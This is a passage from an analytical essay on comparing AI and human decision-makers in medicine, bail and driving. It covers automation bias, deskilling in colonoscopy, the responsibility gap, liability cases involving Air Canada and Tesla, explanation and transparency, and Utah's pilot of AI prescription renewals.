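That correlation also matters for using AI as a second check. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that an AI too unreliable to work alone can still make a laboratory safer. If a researcher notices 80% of hazards, the AI notices 70%, and their errors are independent, only 6% of hazards (20% × 30%) will get past both. With a correlation of 0.41, about 13.5% would. That is still meaningfully better than the 20% the researcher would miss alone, as long as the researcher acts on the AI's warnings and keeps looking just as carefully.

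Shi and colleagues then tried two ways of helping the raters. In one, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the question into parts and suggested answers to those it was confident about. Overall accuracy hardly moved, going from 62.5% to 61.7% with the first method and 64.5% with the second. The changes underneath were much larger:

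| | Unaided people | People with AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where Sonnet was wrong (three possible answers) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Accuracy where Gemini was wrong (question in parts) | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Where the models were right, the raters who had help improved by 7.3 and 11.5 points. The help made people's answers more like the AI's, but a checker needs to judge independently. On detailed plans that were actually unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the first method and to 84.9% with the second. These comparisons weren't a controlled experiment, so some of the change may have other causes. The second method also left people little to do, since Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts on one set of questions.

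Letting the AI handle only some of the questions didn't work much better. Shi and colleagues tested rules that chose between the human's answer and the AI's, mostly by comparing how confident each was. Across 260 set-ups, even the best rule for each, picked in hindsight, averaged 0.3 points below the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. The models' confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones reliably enough. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one only 73% of the time, and Gemini's only 68%.

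Dividing the work by type of case may be easier, because nobody has to judge the AI's confidence in each answer. Sánchez describes an AI that screens people with diabetes for eye damage without a specialist checking its reading. In a trial of 900 people, it caught 87.2% of those with eye damage and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without. A clinic can decide in advance to use it for this screening and keep its specialists for everything else.

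### Judges who see a risk score

The judge in the Wisconsin bail trial saw the tool's recommendation in only some cases, so the trial also measured the effect of the advice. Ben-Michael and colleagues report that the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and 75.5% when the judge had. With or without the recommendation, the judge required cash bail about as often, in roughly a quarter of cases, and made errors at the same rate.

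This result will disappoint anyone who hoped the tool would improve bail decisions. But the tool alone made more errors than the judge, so the judge was probably right not to follow it more closely.

Other studies find small effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe one laboratory experiment in which people changed their predictions of reoffending in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, advice made people more accurate, but they still did significantly worse than the algorithm. An analysis that pooled 22 studies of real courts and similar settings found modest falls in imprisonment and reoffending after officials introduced risk tools. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the falls may have had other causes.

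A court where judges keep the final say, as they nearly always do, therefore shouldn't expect the gains that Kleinberg and colleagues found when they simulated letting an algorithm decide in New York. The benefit depends on which recommendations the judges reject. In the mid-Atlantic city, most judges chose badly and a few chose well.

### Automation bias

Judges tend to ignore advice, but automation bias can lead people in other jobs to trust it too much. Sánchez cites experiments in which people reading mammograms became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In another trial, doctors trained to use AI still followed its mistaken advice. Sánchez rates this evidence weaker than the evidence that AI helps doctors detect things, because it comes from single studies or artificial settings.

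*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically how accurate advice can mislead even an attentive person who counts the same evidence twice.

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease. A blood test result that is four times as likely if the patient has the disease raises the odds of disease to 4 to 1. But the doctor's examination produces a finding that is six times as likely if the patient is healthy. Together, the evidence gives odds of 4 to 6, or a 40% chance of disease, so the doctor is right to lean towards healthy.

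Now an AI that has seen only the blood test reports an 80% chance of disease, which is correct given that evidence. If the doctor treats this as new information, the doctor counts the blood test twice. The odds become 16 to 6, or a 73% chance, and the doctor diagnoses a disease that the patient probably doesn't have.

In Amin and colleagues' model, advice helps most when the AI has evidence that the person lacks. When both rely on much the same evidence, a weak AI can make the person's decisions worse, and the institution would do better to withhold the AI's advice. Telling doctors what the AI has and hasn't seen would help them avoid those worse decisions.

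Shi and colleagues also suggest showing people the evidence an AI has gathered without its verdict, or asking for their own answer before showing them the AI's. The second remedy preserves a judgment the AI hasn't influenced, even if the person later changes their mind. Neither removes the pressure on a professional who expects to be blamed for overruling a machine.

### Does the human baseline move?

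If people lose skill by working with AI, later comparisons will make the AI look better even if it hasn't improved. Suppose the clinicians in the hospital example come to miss 13% of findings unaided instead of 10%, while the AI's error rate stays the same. The AI's lead then grows from 5 percentage points to 8.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI software can mark possible polyps on the screen as a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 doctors at four Polish centres that began using such software in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the software was introduced, examinations were randomly assigned to be done with or without it, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. In examinations without AI, the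 doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software was introduced and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

But something other than AI may have caused it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Osmani also doubts that someone with decades of experience could lose real skill in three months. The doctors may just have got used to waiting for the software's marks, a habit they might drop quickly without the software.

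A later Norwegian trial tested that more directly. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.) They counted the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

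| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the AI. Allowing for differences between patients, neither group did detectably better or worse after losing the AI than before they had it.

This is good news, but it doesn't refute the Polish result, and the claim that AI erodes skill remains plausible but unproven. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the AI, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose anything. Their results are also compatible with a fall of up to about 5 points. The trial ignored polyps smaller than 5 mm, and Sánchez notes that AI's gains in one large trial were concentrated in small growths, so a loss of skill might be concentrated there too. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025),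 in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even report that learning with AI improved trainees' later colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from what they call skill reallocation in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study. In skill reallocation, a doctor who practises spotting polyps less may use the freed attention for other parts of the examination. They think this is harmless unless the hospital lets doctors lose the skills they need when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend regular sessions with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it.

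Budzyń and two co-authors, replying in the same issue, call their own study hypothesis-generating. They also warn that a trial will overstate AI's benefit if doctors in the comparison group have already lost skill by using AI on other days. In one trial that Sánchez describes, doctors found adenomas in 40.4% of patients without AI and 54.8% with it. If lost skill had lowered the rate without AI by six percentage points, it would account for over a third of that gain. A hospital can guard against this problem by measuring its doctors' skill before introducing the software, because it may not be able to do so afterwards.

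### When a reviewer makes the system worse

Some defenders of AI would answer that the person should have no part in the decision. If the AI is clearly better, a human reviewer has more chances to overturn right answers than to correct wrong ones.

Suppose an AI is right on 99% of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, a clinician is right on 90%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 108 cases, and the AI is right in 99 of those and the clinician in 9. A reviewer who overrules the AI in 20 of these cases might correct 8 of its 9 errors but also change 12 correct answers to wrong ones, leaving 986 correct answers instead of the AI's 990. In Amin and colleagues' model, AI alone eventually beats a human-AI team as the AI improves, unless people also get better at using its advice.

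This is a strong objection to adding a reviewer simply because it sounds safe. But it applies only where someone has shown that the AI alone does better on those cases, and most experiments with generative AI haven't tested the AI alone. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, want developers to test people and AI together much more often, since many systems are used that way. They accept that a self-driving car also needs testing by itself, because a passenger who has stopped watching the road can't be expected to take over.

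A reviewer may also be worth having for the rare day when the AI fails everywhere. In the earlier example, the AI missed the same finding in 100 patients, and the region had 20 emergency beds. If clinicians had read every scan before seeing the AI's answer, they would have caught about 90 of the cases, and there would have been ample beds for the other ten. If they had looked at the AI's answer first and questioned only one in ten, 90 patients would have needed emergency beds, far more than the region had.

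## Who answers when a machine is wrong

A hospital may keep a clinician in charge even where an AI does better alone, because it wants a person to answer for mistakes. Under premise 5 of the human-baseline objection, that outcomes are what matter, this is a good reason only if having someone answerable changes how patients fare. But suppose the AI misses the rare finding in a patient's scan and the patient falls seriously ill. The patient may accept that clinicians miss it twice as often and still want to know why the AI missed it, who was at fault, who will pay for the treatment, and what the hospital will do to prevent another miss.

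An institution can meet one of these demands and ignore the others. An insurer can pay a patient without anyone explaining the mistake, and a surgeon can apologise sincerely and then repeat it. Some of the demands matter even to a person who cares only about outcomes, because compensation helps injured patients and gives the companies that pay it a reason to make fewer errors. The dispute over premise 5 is about whether people deserve an explanation, or someone to blame, even when neither would improve outcomes.

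The human baseline for accountability is lower than critics of AI sometimes assume. In 1991 Russell Localio and colleagues compared hospital records in New York with malpractice claims and found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence had filed a claim. American judges are immune from damages for their rulings, so a defendant whom a judge wrongly jails usually can't sue the judge.

### The responsibility gap

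The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap in a 2004 paper on machines that learn. It is a case in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly hold any person responsible. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007, and added a step about the machine itself. Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it.
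2. A system that learns may act in ways that neither its developer nor its user can predict or control.
3. When it causes harm in such a way, it is therefore unfair to blame the developer or the user.
4. It makes no sense to blame the machine, because nobody can punish something that can't suffer.
5. So there is nobody whom it is fair to blame.

Matthias thought that society could not realistically give such machines up and would have to face the gap. Sparrow, by contrast, argued that killing in war is permissible only if someone can answer for the deaths, so armies should not use weapons that choose their own targets. He compared the programmers of such a weapon to parents, whom we don't blame for what their adult children do.

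The step from 2 to 3 is the weakest. A developer that has tested its AI on thousands of scans knows that the AI misses about 5% of findings, even if the developer can't predict which patient it will fail next. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose can't predict whom it will bite either, but we still blame them. It can be fair to blame a developer for testing a system badly, or a hospital for ignoring signs of a fault, even though neither foresaw the particular error.

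Sometimes, though, a patient may have nobody to blame for an AI's miss, because the developer tested the AI properly and the hospital chose it because it halves the number of misses. The same can happen when a careful clinician misses a faint finding. Suppose carelessness causes 3 of the clinicians' 10 misses in the hospital example, and careless development causes 1 of the AI's 5. Switching to the AI then reduces the misses for which nobody is to blame from 7 to 4. On these numbers, someone who objects to harm for which nobody is to blame should prefer the AI.

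Sparrow's argument is more persuasive about war than it would be about medicine. A deliberate killing needs a justification that somebody can give and defend, whereas a missed finding is an accident everyone was trying to avoid.

### Is there really a gap, and is it always bad?

Daniel Tigard denied in a 2021 paper that machines create a responsibility gap. He pointed out that holding someone responsible can mean several things, such as demanding their reasons, criticising their character or imposing a penalty. A hospital might deserve a penalty for a mistake that does not reflect badly on any individual's character. Tigard thinks these practices are flexible enough to cover harm done by machines.

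In 2022, Peter Königs put the burden of proof on people who believe in the gap, asking them to say exactly when one occurs and why it would be a problem. One worry is that companies may take less care if nobody blames them. But a government can fine a company, or make it pay for every injury its product causes, without proving that anyone deserves blame. Königs's argument is a good challenge to premise 5, because many complaints about the gap are worries about future harm.

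A more ordinary difficulty arises when many people each contribute a little to an error. If an AI misreads a scan, the developer may blame the hospital's old scanner, the hospital may blame the developer, and both may blame the clinician who signed the report. A patient can spend years finding out which of them to sue. Lawmakers can prevent much of this by naming the responsible party in advance, as Britain's Automated Vehicles Act does for self-driving cars.

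John Danaher argued, also in 2022, that a responsibility gap is sometimes welcome. In a tragic choice, every option wrongs somebody. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients has to abandon one of them, and may feel guilty for years. Danaher suggests that letting a machine choose can spare the doctor some of that burden. He accepts that this has drawbacks and doesn't recommend it for every hard choice.

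This is humane, but it applies to few of the decisions in which people compare error rates. Missing a finding isn't a tragic choice, because the right answer was to find it. Even with the ventilator, somebody has to decide how the machine should rank patients, so delegation may relieve the doctor on the ward but leave the officials who wrote the rule with much to answer for.

### Blame falls on the nearest person

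The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried more that blame would fall on the wrong person than that it would disappear. In her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*, she studied how people explained accidents involving automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

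One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the plane. They made serious errors, but automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude. Many accounts of the crash still focused on the pilots.

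The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 fits the same pattern. An Uber test car hit her while she was walking her bicycle across a road at night. Uber hadn't designed the software to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk, and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was not watching the road. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks, and prosecutors later decided that the company was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

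Elish chose her cases as warnings, so they can't show how often this happens. But they cast doubt on the idea that a hospital can make an AI accountable by having a clinician sign its reports. If the AI is right 99 times in 100 and the clinician has a minute for each scan, the clinician will probably miss many of the errors and may take the blame for them. A signature is useful only if the person signing has the time, information and authority to disagree.

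### Air Canada, Tesla and who pays

Courts have found it fairly easy to make a company pay when its AI gives a customer wrong information. In 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket immediately and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund.

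In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees, because its chatbot had misled him. Air Canada had argued, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this argument remarkable. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada said it would comply. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault. Moffatt would probably have had the same claim if an employee had misled him, so replacing a person with an AI changes very little for compensation of this kind.

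Fault is harder to assign in a fatal crash, because several parties may share it. In April 2019 George McGee dropped his phone while his Tesla was traveling through Key Largo, Florida, on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. As he bent down to look for the phone, the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

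In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million and that the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, was solely to blame and that carmakers don't insure everyone against reckless drivers. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

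Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the case as pending in August 2026. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support the company. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, they want the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million. They argue that excessive awards discourage useful innovation.

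Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects instead that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But the driver's share of the blame doesn't settle whether Tesla was reckless. A driver can be reckless in looking for a phone, and a company can also be reckless in how it designs or advertises the system he was relying on.

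The jury's verdict is some evidence against a gloomy reading of Elish, since it gave the nearest human most of the responsibility but not all of it. It was also the first verdict by a federal jury on a fatal Autopilot accident, more than six years after the crash. (Autopilot requires the driver to supervise, so the case doesn't show how a jury would treat a car that drives itself.)

Compensation can also come without any public explanation. In September 2026 Tesla settled a lawsuit over a 2023 crash in which a car on Autopilot hit a fire engine, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. The terms are confidential, according to *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The family may be satisfied, but other drivers learn little about what went wrong.

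Shared errors also complicate compensation. If each missed finding in the hospital example led to a $1 million claim, the AI company would owe $5 million on average. But if the AI failed on all 100 patients at once, the company would owe $100 million and might go bankrupt just when patients needed the money. Clinicians' errors are more scattered, so a single insurer is less likely to face all the claims together. A regulator that relies on an AI company to pay should therefore make it insure against the worst case as well as the average one.

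### Do people explain themselves any better?

A defendant who loses in court wants to know why. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, an article on whether people have a right to a human decision, Cox (2026) notes that the defendant might be asking for a description of how the judge or machine reached the decision or for a justification for accepting it. Defendants usually want the two to match. If a judge rules against someone because of his clothes and then writes a sound legal opinion, the opinion may justify the ruling, but it hides the real reason.

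Critics say modern AI can't provide a matching explanation. The system may be too complex for anyone to follow, or it may rely on patterns that predict well but make no sense to people as reasons. Developers can build a second, simpler model to explain the first, but it only approximates the original.

Cox replies that an honest, rational human judge often can't provide a matching explanation either. In her example, somebody sees an empty self-driving car careering towards a crowded intersection and hacks it to make it turn. The car hits a cyclist, who sues. The judge is equally drawn to two views of the law. Under one, the cyclist obviously wins, because nobody may use another person's body merely as a means of saving others. Under the other, the hacker obviously wins, because the emergency is a complete defence.

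The judge can't decide between them, and a mistake would be equally bad either way, so it is rational to toss a coin. Suppose the coin favours the hacker. The judge could admit to the coin toss in the written opinion, but that would be a mistake on both views:

| Ruling | If the first view is right | If the second view is right |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist wins | right | obviously wrong |
| Hacker wins | obviously wrong | right |
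| Hacker wins, and the judge admits tossing a coin | obviously wrong | obviously wrong |

Both views agree that the case has an obvious answer, so an opinion that calls it a toss-up must be wrong. The judge would do better to rule for the hacker and give the second view's reasons, even though those reasons didn't decide the case. Cox argues that a judge's stated reasons can also differ from the deciding ones when the judge isn't evenly torn and uses a more sophisticated method than a coin.

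The example works only if candour is wrong on both views. A judge who thought the law required complete honesty about doubt would have a reason to mention the coin. Even so, Cox argues convincingly that people can't demand a complete account of its real reasons from a machine on the assumption that judges already give one.

A written opinion is useful even when it leaves out the judge's real reasons. An appeal court can check whether the stated reasons support the ruling, and a defendant can point out that the judge relied on somebody else's criminal record. Reasons produced by an AI system could be useful in the same way, as long as a court could check them and reverse the result.

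Other philosophers have argued about whether it is fair to demand more transparency from machines than from people. John Zerilli and three co-authors suggested in 2019 that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent people are. We don't ask a judge to describe what her neurons were doing. Zerilli and his co-authors would ask an algorithm for the kind of reasons we accept from a person.

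Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh disagreed in a 2022 paper, arguing that a double standard is justified in some situations. One reason to agree with them is that AI errors are unfamiliar. If a radiologist says she called a scan abnormal because of a shadow on the left lung, her colleagues can guess how she would read similar scans. An AI may produce the same sentence when its answer really depended on the make of the scanner. An engineer would then have to examine the system itself to find the fault.

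It can also be reasonable to hold a machine to a higher standard than a person when it can meet one. Companies keep some algorithms secret for commercial reasons and could disclose them. Wisconsin's Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, in 2016 after a defendant complained that he couldn't check its accuracy because its developer treated the method as a trade secret. The court allowed judges to use the score but required warnings about its limitations. Solove and Matsumi cite a later experiment in which those warnings had no significant effect on people's decisions. Access to the method would probably have helped the defendant more than a warning did.

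Demanding transparency can lead to deaths if it means using a worse system. Suppose an AI that clinicians can fully understand misses 7% of findings, and one that they can't understand misses 5%. Choosing the first would mean missing two more findings in every 100. Most patients would rather have good evidence that the AI works than an explanation of how it works. A defendant facing prison has a stronger need for an explanation, because without one there may be no way to challenge a mistake.

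### A human decision or a better one

In a 2020 article, the law professor Aziz Huq challenged the idea of a right to a human decision. Cox explains Huq's point that people have already made many judgments by the time a machine decides a case. They chose its objective and data and decided when to use it. People who demand a human decision are demanding that someone exercise judgment after the machine has been applied to the individual.

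Huq doubts that fairness, dignity or due process generally requires a right to a human decision. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, one that works as it should and respects privacy and equality. Cox calls this the Better Decision Argument, because it replaces the right to a human decision with a right to whichever decision is better. It is a more careful version of premise 5, in which "better" can include more than a lower error rate.

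Solove and Matsumi reply that machines often change the decision they are supposed to improve. They say that comparing machines with people is comparing apples to oranges, "not rotten apples to fresh ones". Algorithms work most easily with countable things, so an institution that adopts one may give those things more weight without deciding to.

Their example is a law school that uses an algorithm to choose students who will pass the bar exam and get well-paid jobs. The algorithm might predict this very accurately, but it would also tend to turn away applicants who would fail the exam once and then pass, or who want to work for a charity or go into politics. If the school measured only how well it predicted exam results and salaries, its admissions would seem to have improved, even though it was losing students it used to value.

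Sentencing raises the same problem more sharply, since a prediction of reoffending doesn't show how much weight a judge should give it. Solove and Matsumi add that reoffending depends partly on the sentence itself, since education in prison can make it less likely and contact with other prisoners can make it more likely. There is no fixed fact about the person for the tool to get right or wrong, so they doubt that people can call a sentence "accurate" at all. This is a serious difficulty for premises 2 and 5, which both require an agreed way to tell a good decision from a bad one.

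This difficulty is smaller outside decisions about people. Solove and Matsumi say they are generally not discussing tools such as self-driving cars, and whether a scan shows a tumour doesn't depend on anyone's values. Numbers can sway people too, as Solove and Matsumi admit when they describe how applicants rely on law school rankings. A court could also use a tool only for prediction and leave the weighing to the judge. Solove and Matsumi fear that judges would then give the prediction too much weight, but in the Wisconsin bail trial the judge's decisions hardly changed.

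Their claim that algorithms can't make moral judgments has held up less well. Cox notes that machines have only recently become able to imitate moral reasoning, so Huq's own exception for ethical decisions is now harder to defend on technical grounds. But a model that can write thoughtfully about mercy may still give it the wrong weight, and the people testing the model may disagree about what the right weight is.

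Cox's case against the Better Decision Argument centres on that last problem. A machine needs an objective, and its designers may not know what it should be. More data won't help if they are unsure what is right. Picking the most plausible answer ignores how serious the mistake would be if that answer is wrong. Suppose officials are 60% confident that a sentencing tool should ignore the effect of prison on a defendant's children, and 40% confident that ignoring it would be a grave injustice. If considering that effect would be only a small mistake on the first view, it may be wiser to consider it, even though the officials think the first view is more likely to be right.

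A defender of AI can answer that judges have the same doubts, and that designers could build a system to take these stakes into account or to pass uncertain cases to a person. Cox agrees that engineers have begun to work on machines that express such uncertainty, but she thinks the right approach depends on the setting. A car has no time to deliberate before a crash, so someone has to settle the rule in advance. In a court, the point may be to confront the hard question each time it arises, which a rule fixed across thousands of cases would prevent.

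The remaining case is the person who simply wants another human being to decide. Suppose a court could show, by a standard everyone accepted, that its judges wrongly jail 10 people in every 100 and that an AI would wrongly jail 5. Keeping the judges would then send five more people to jail wrongly so that the others could have a human decision. That is a serious harm, and premise 5 looks strong if the figures are right. But many people would feel wronged if they were jailed before anyone who could be moved by their story had listened to it. Some would even accept a higher risk of error to be heard, which is hard to explain if only the error rate matters.

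An institution could let people choose between a human and an AI when their choice doesn't harm anyone else. A hospital, for example, could offer patients either a clinician's reading or the AI's. Few patients would probably accept double the risk of a missed disease to have a human reader. Courts can't easily offer the same choice, because a decision to release someone also affects the public.

### Utah's prescription renewals

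Utah is testing several of these ideas with real patients. In January 2026 the state approved a 12-month pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic, a health technology startup, renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. Deseret News (2026) reports that it was the country's first state-approved programme to let an AI legally take part in decisions about prescription renewals. The AI can renew a drug a licensed professional has already prescribed, but it can't start a new treatment, change a treatment plan or renew controlled drugs. State and federal laws don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived those requirements and the FDA has signalled that it won't intervene.

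Normally, the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible if it causes a problem. Michelle Mello, a health law professor quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, says it isn't clear whether an AI company has the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has yet asked a court to decide. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that covers its AI. Its co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told IT Brief UK that "we will take the risk", and predicted that the system would be "infinitely safer than a human doctor".

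If the insurer pays promptly, patients could be better protected than many people injured by doctors. But the insurance only provides compensation. A patient who suffers a bad reaction may also want to know why the AI approved the renewal, and the state needs to know whether the AI will repeat the mistake.

The pilot has safeguards meant to catch such mistakes. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, explains that a physician must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The AI can then renew prescriptions in that class by itself, and physicians check a random sample of about 10%. Even 250 reviews without an error would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.2%, by the same method that gives the 275 million miles for driverless cars. If a later fault affected ten patients, the sample would have a 35% chance of missing all of them (0.9 to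 the tenth power). The sample is therefore more likely to catch common faults than rare ones, and the state will also need reports from patients and pharmacists.

Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. At that rate, 250 reviews would turn up two or three disagreements, and somebody would have to work out who was right in each. The company analyses its own disagreements and sends the results to the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months after the launch, reported no serious safety incidents and no disagreements that carried more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to trick the system.

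But at that stage a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, so, as with the Swedish breast-screening trial, the good record can't show how safe the AI would be alone. The practitioners could also end up in the position Elish described if they had to approve requests too quickly to check them properly.

In July the state's medical board still wanted the pilot halted, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026). Utah has instead expanded its experiment. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October it included pilots by three other companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. Mello had warned about this kind of growth, in which officials approve one limited use of AI and soon find that they have accepted many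 more. The Office can require changes if it sees a risk, but after three months it had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.
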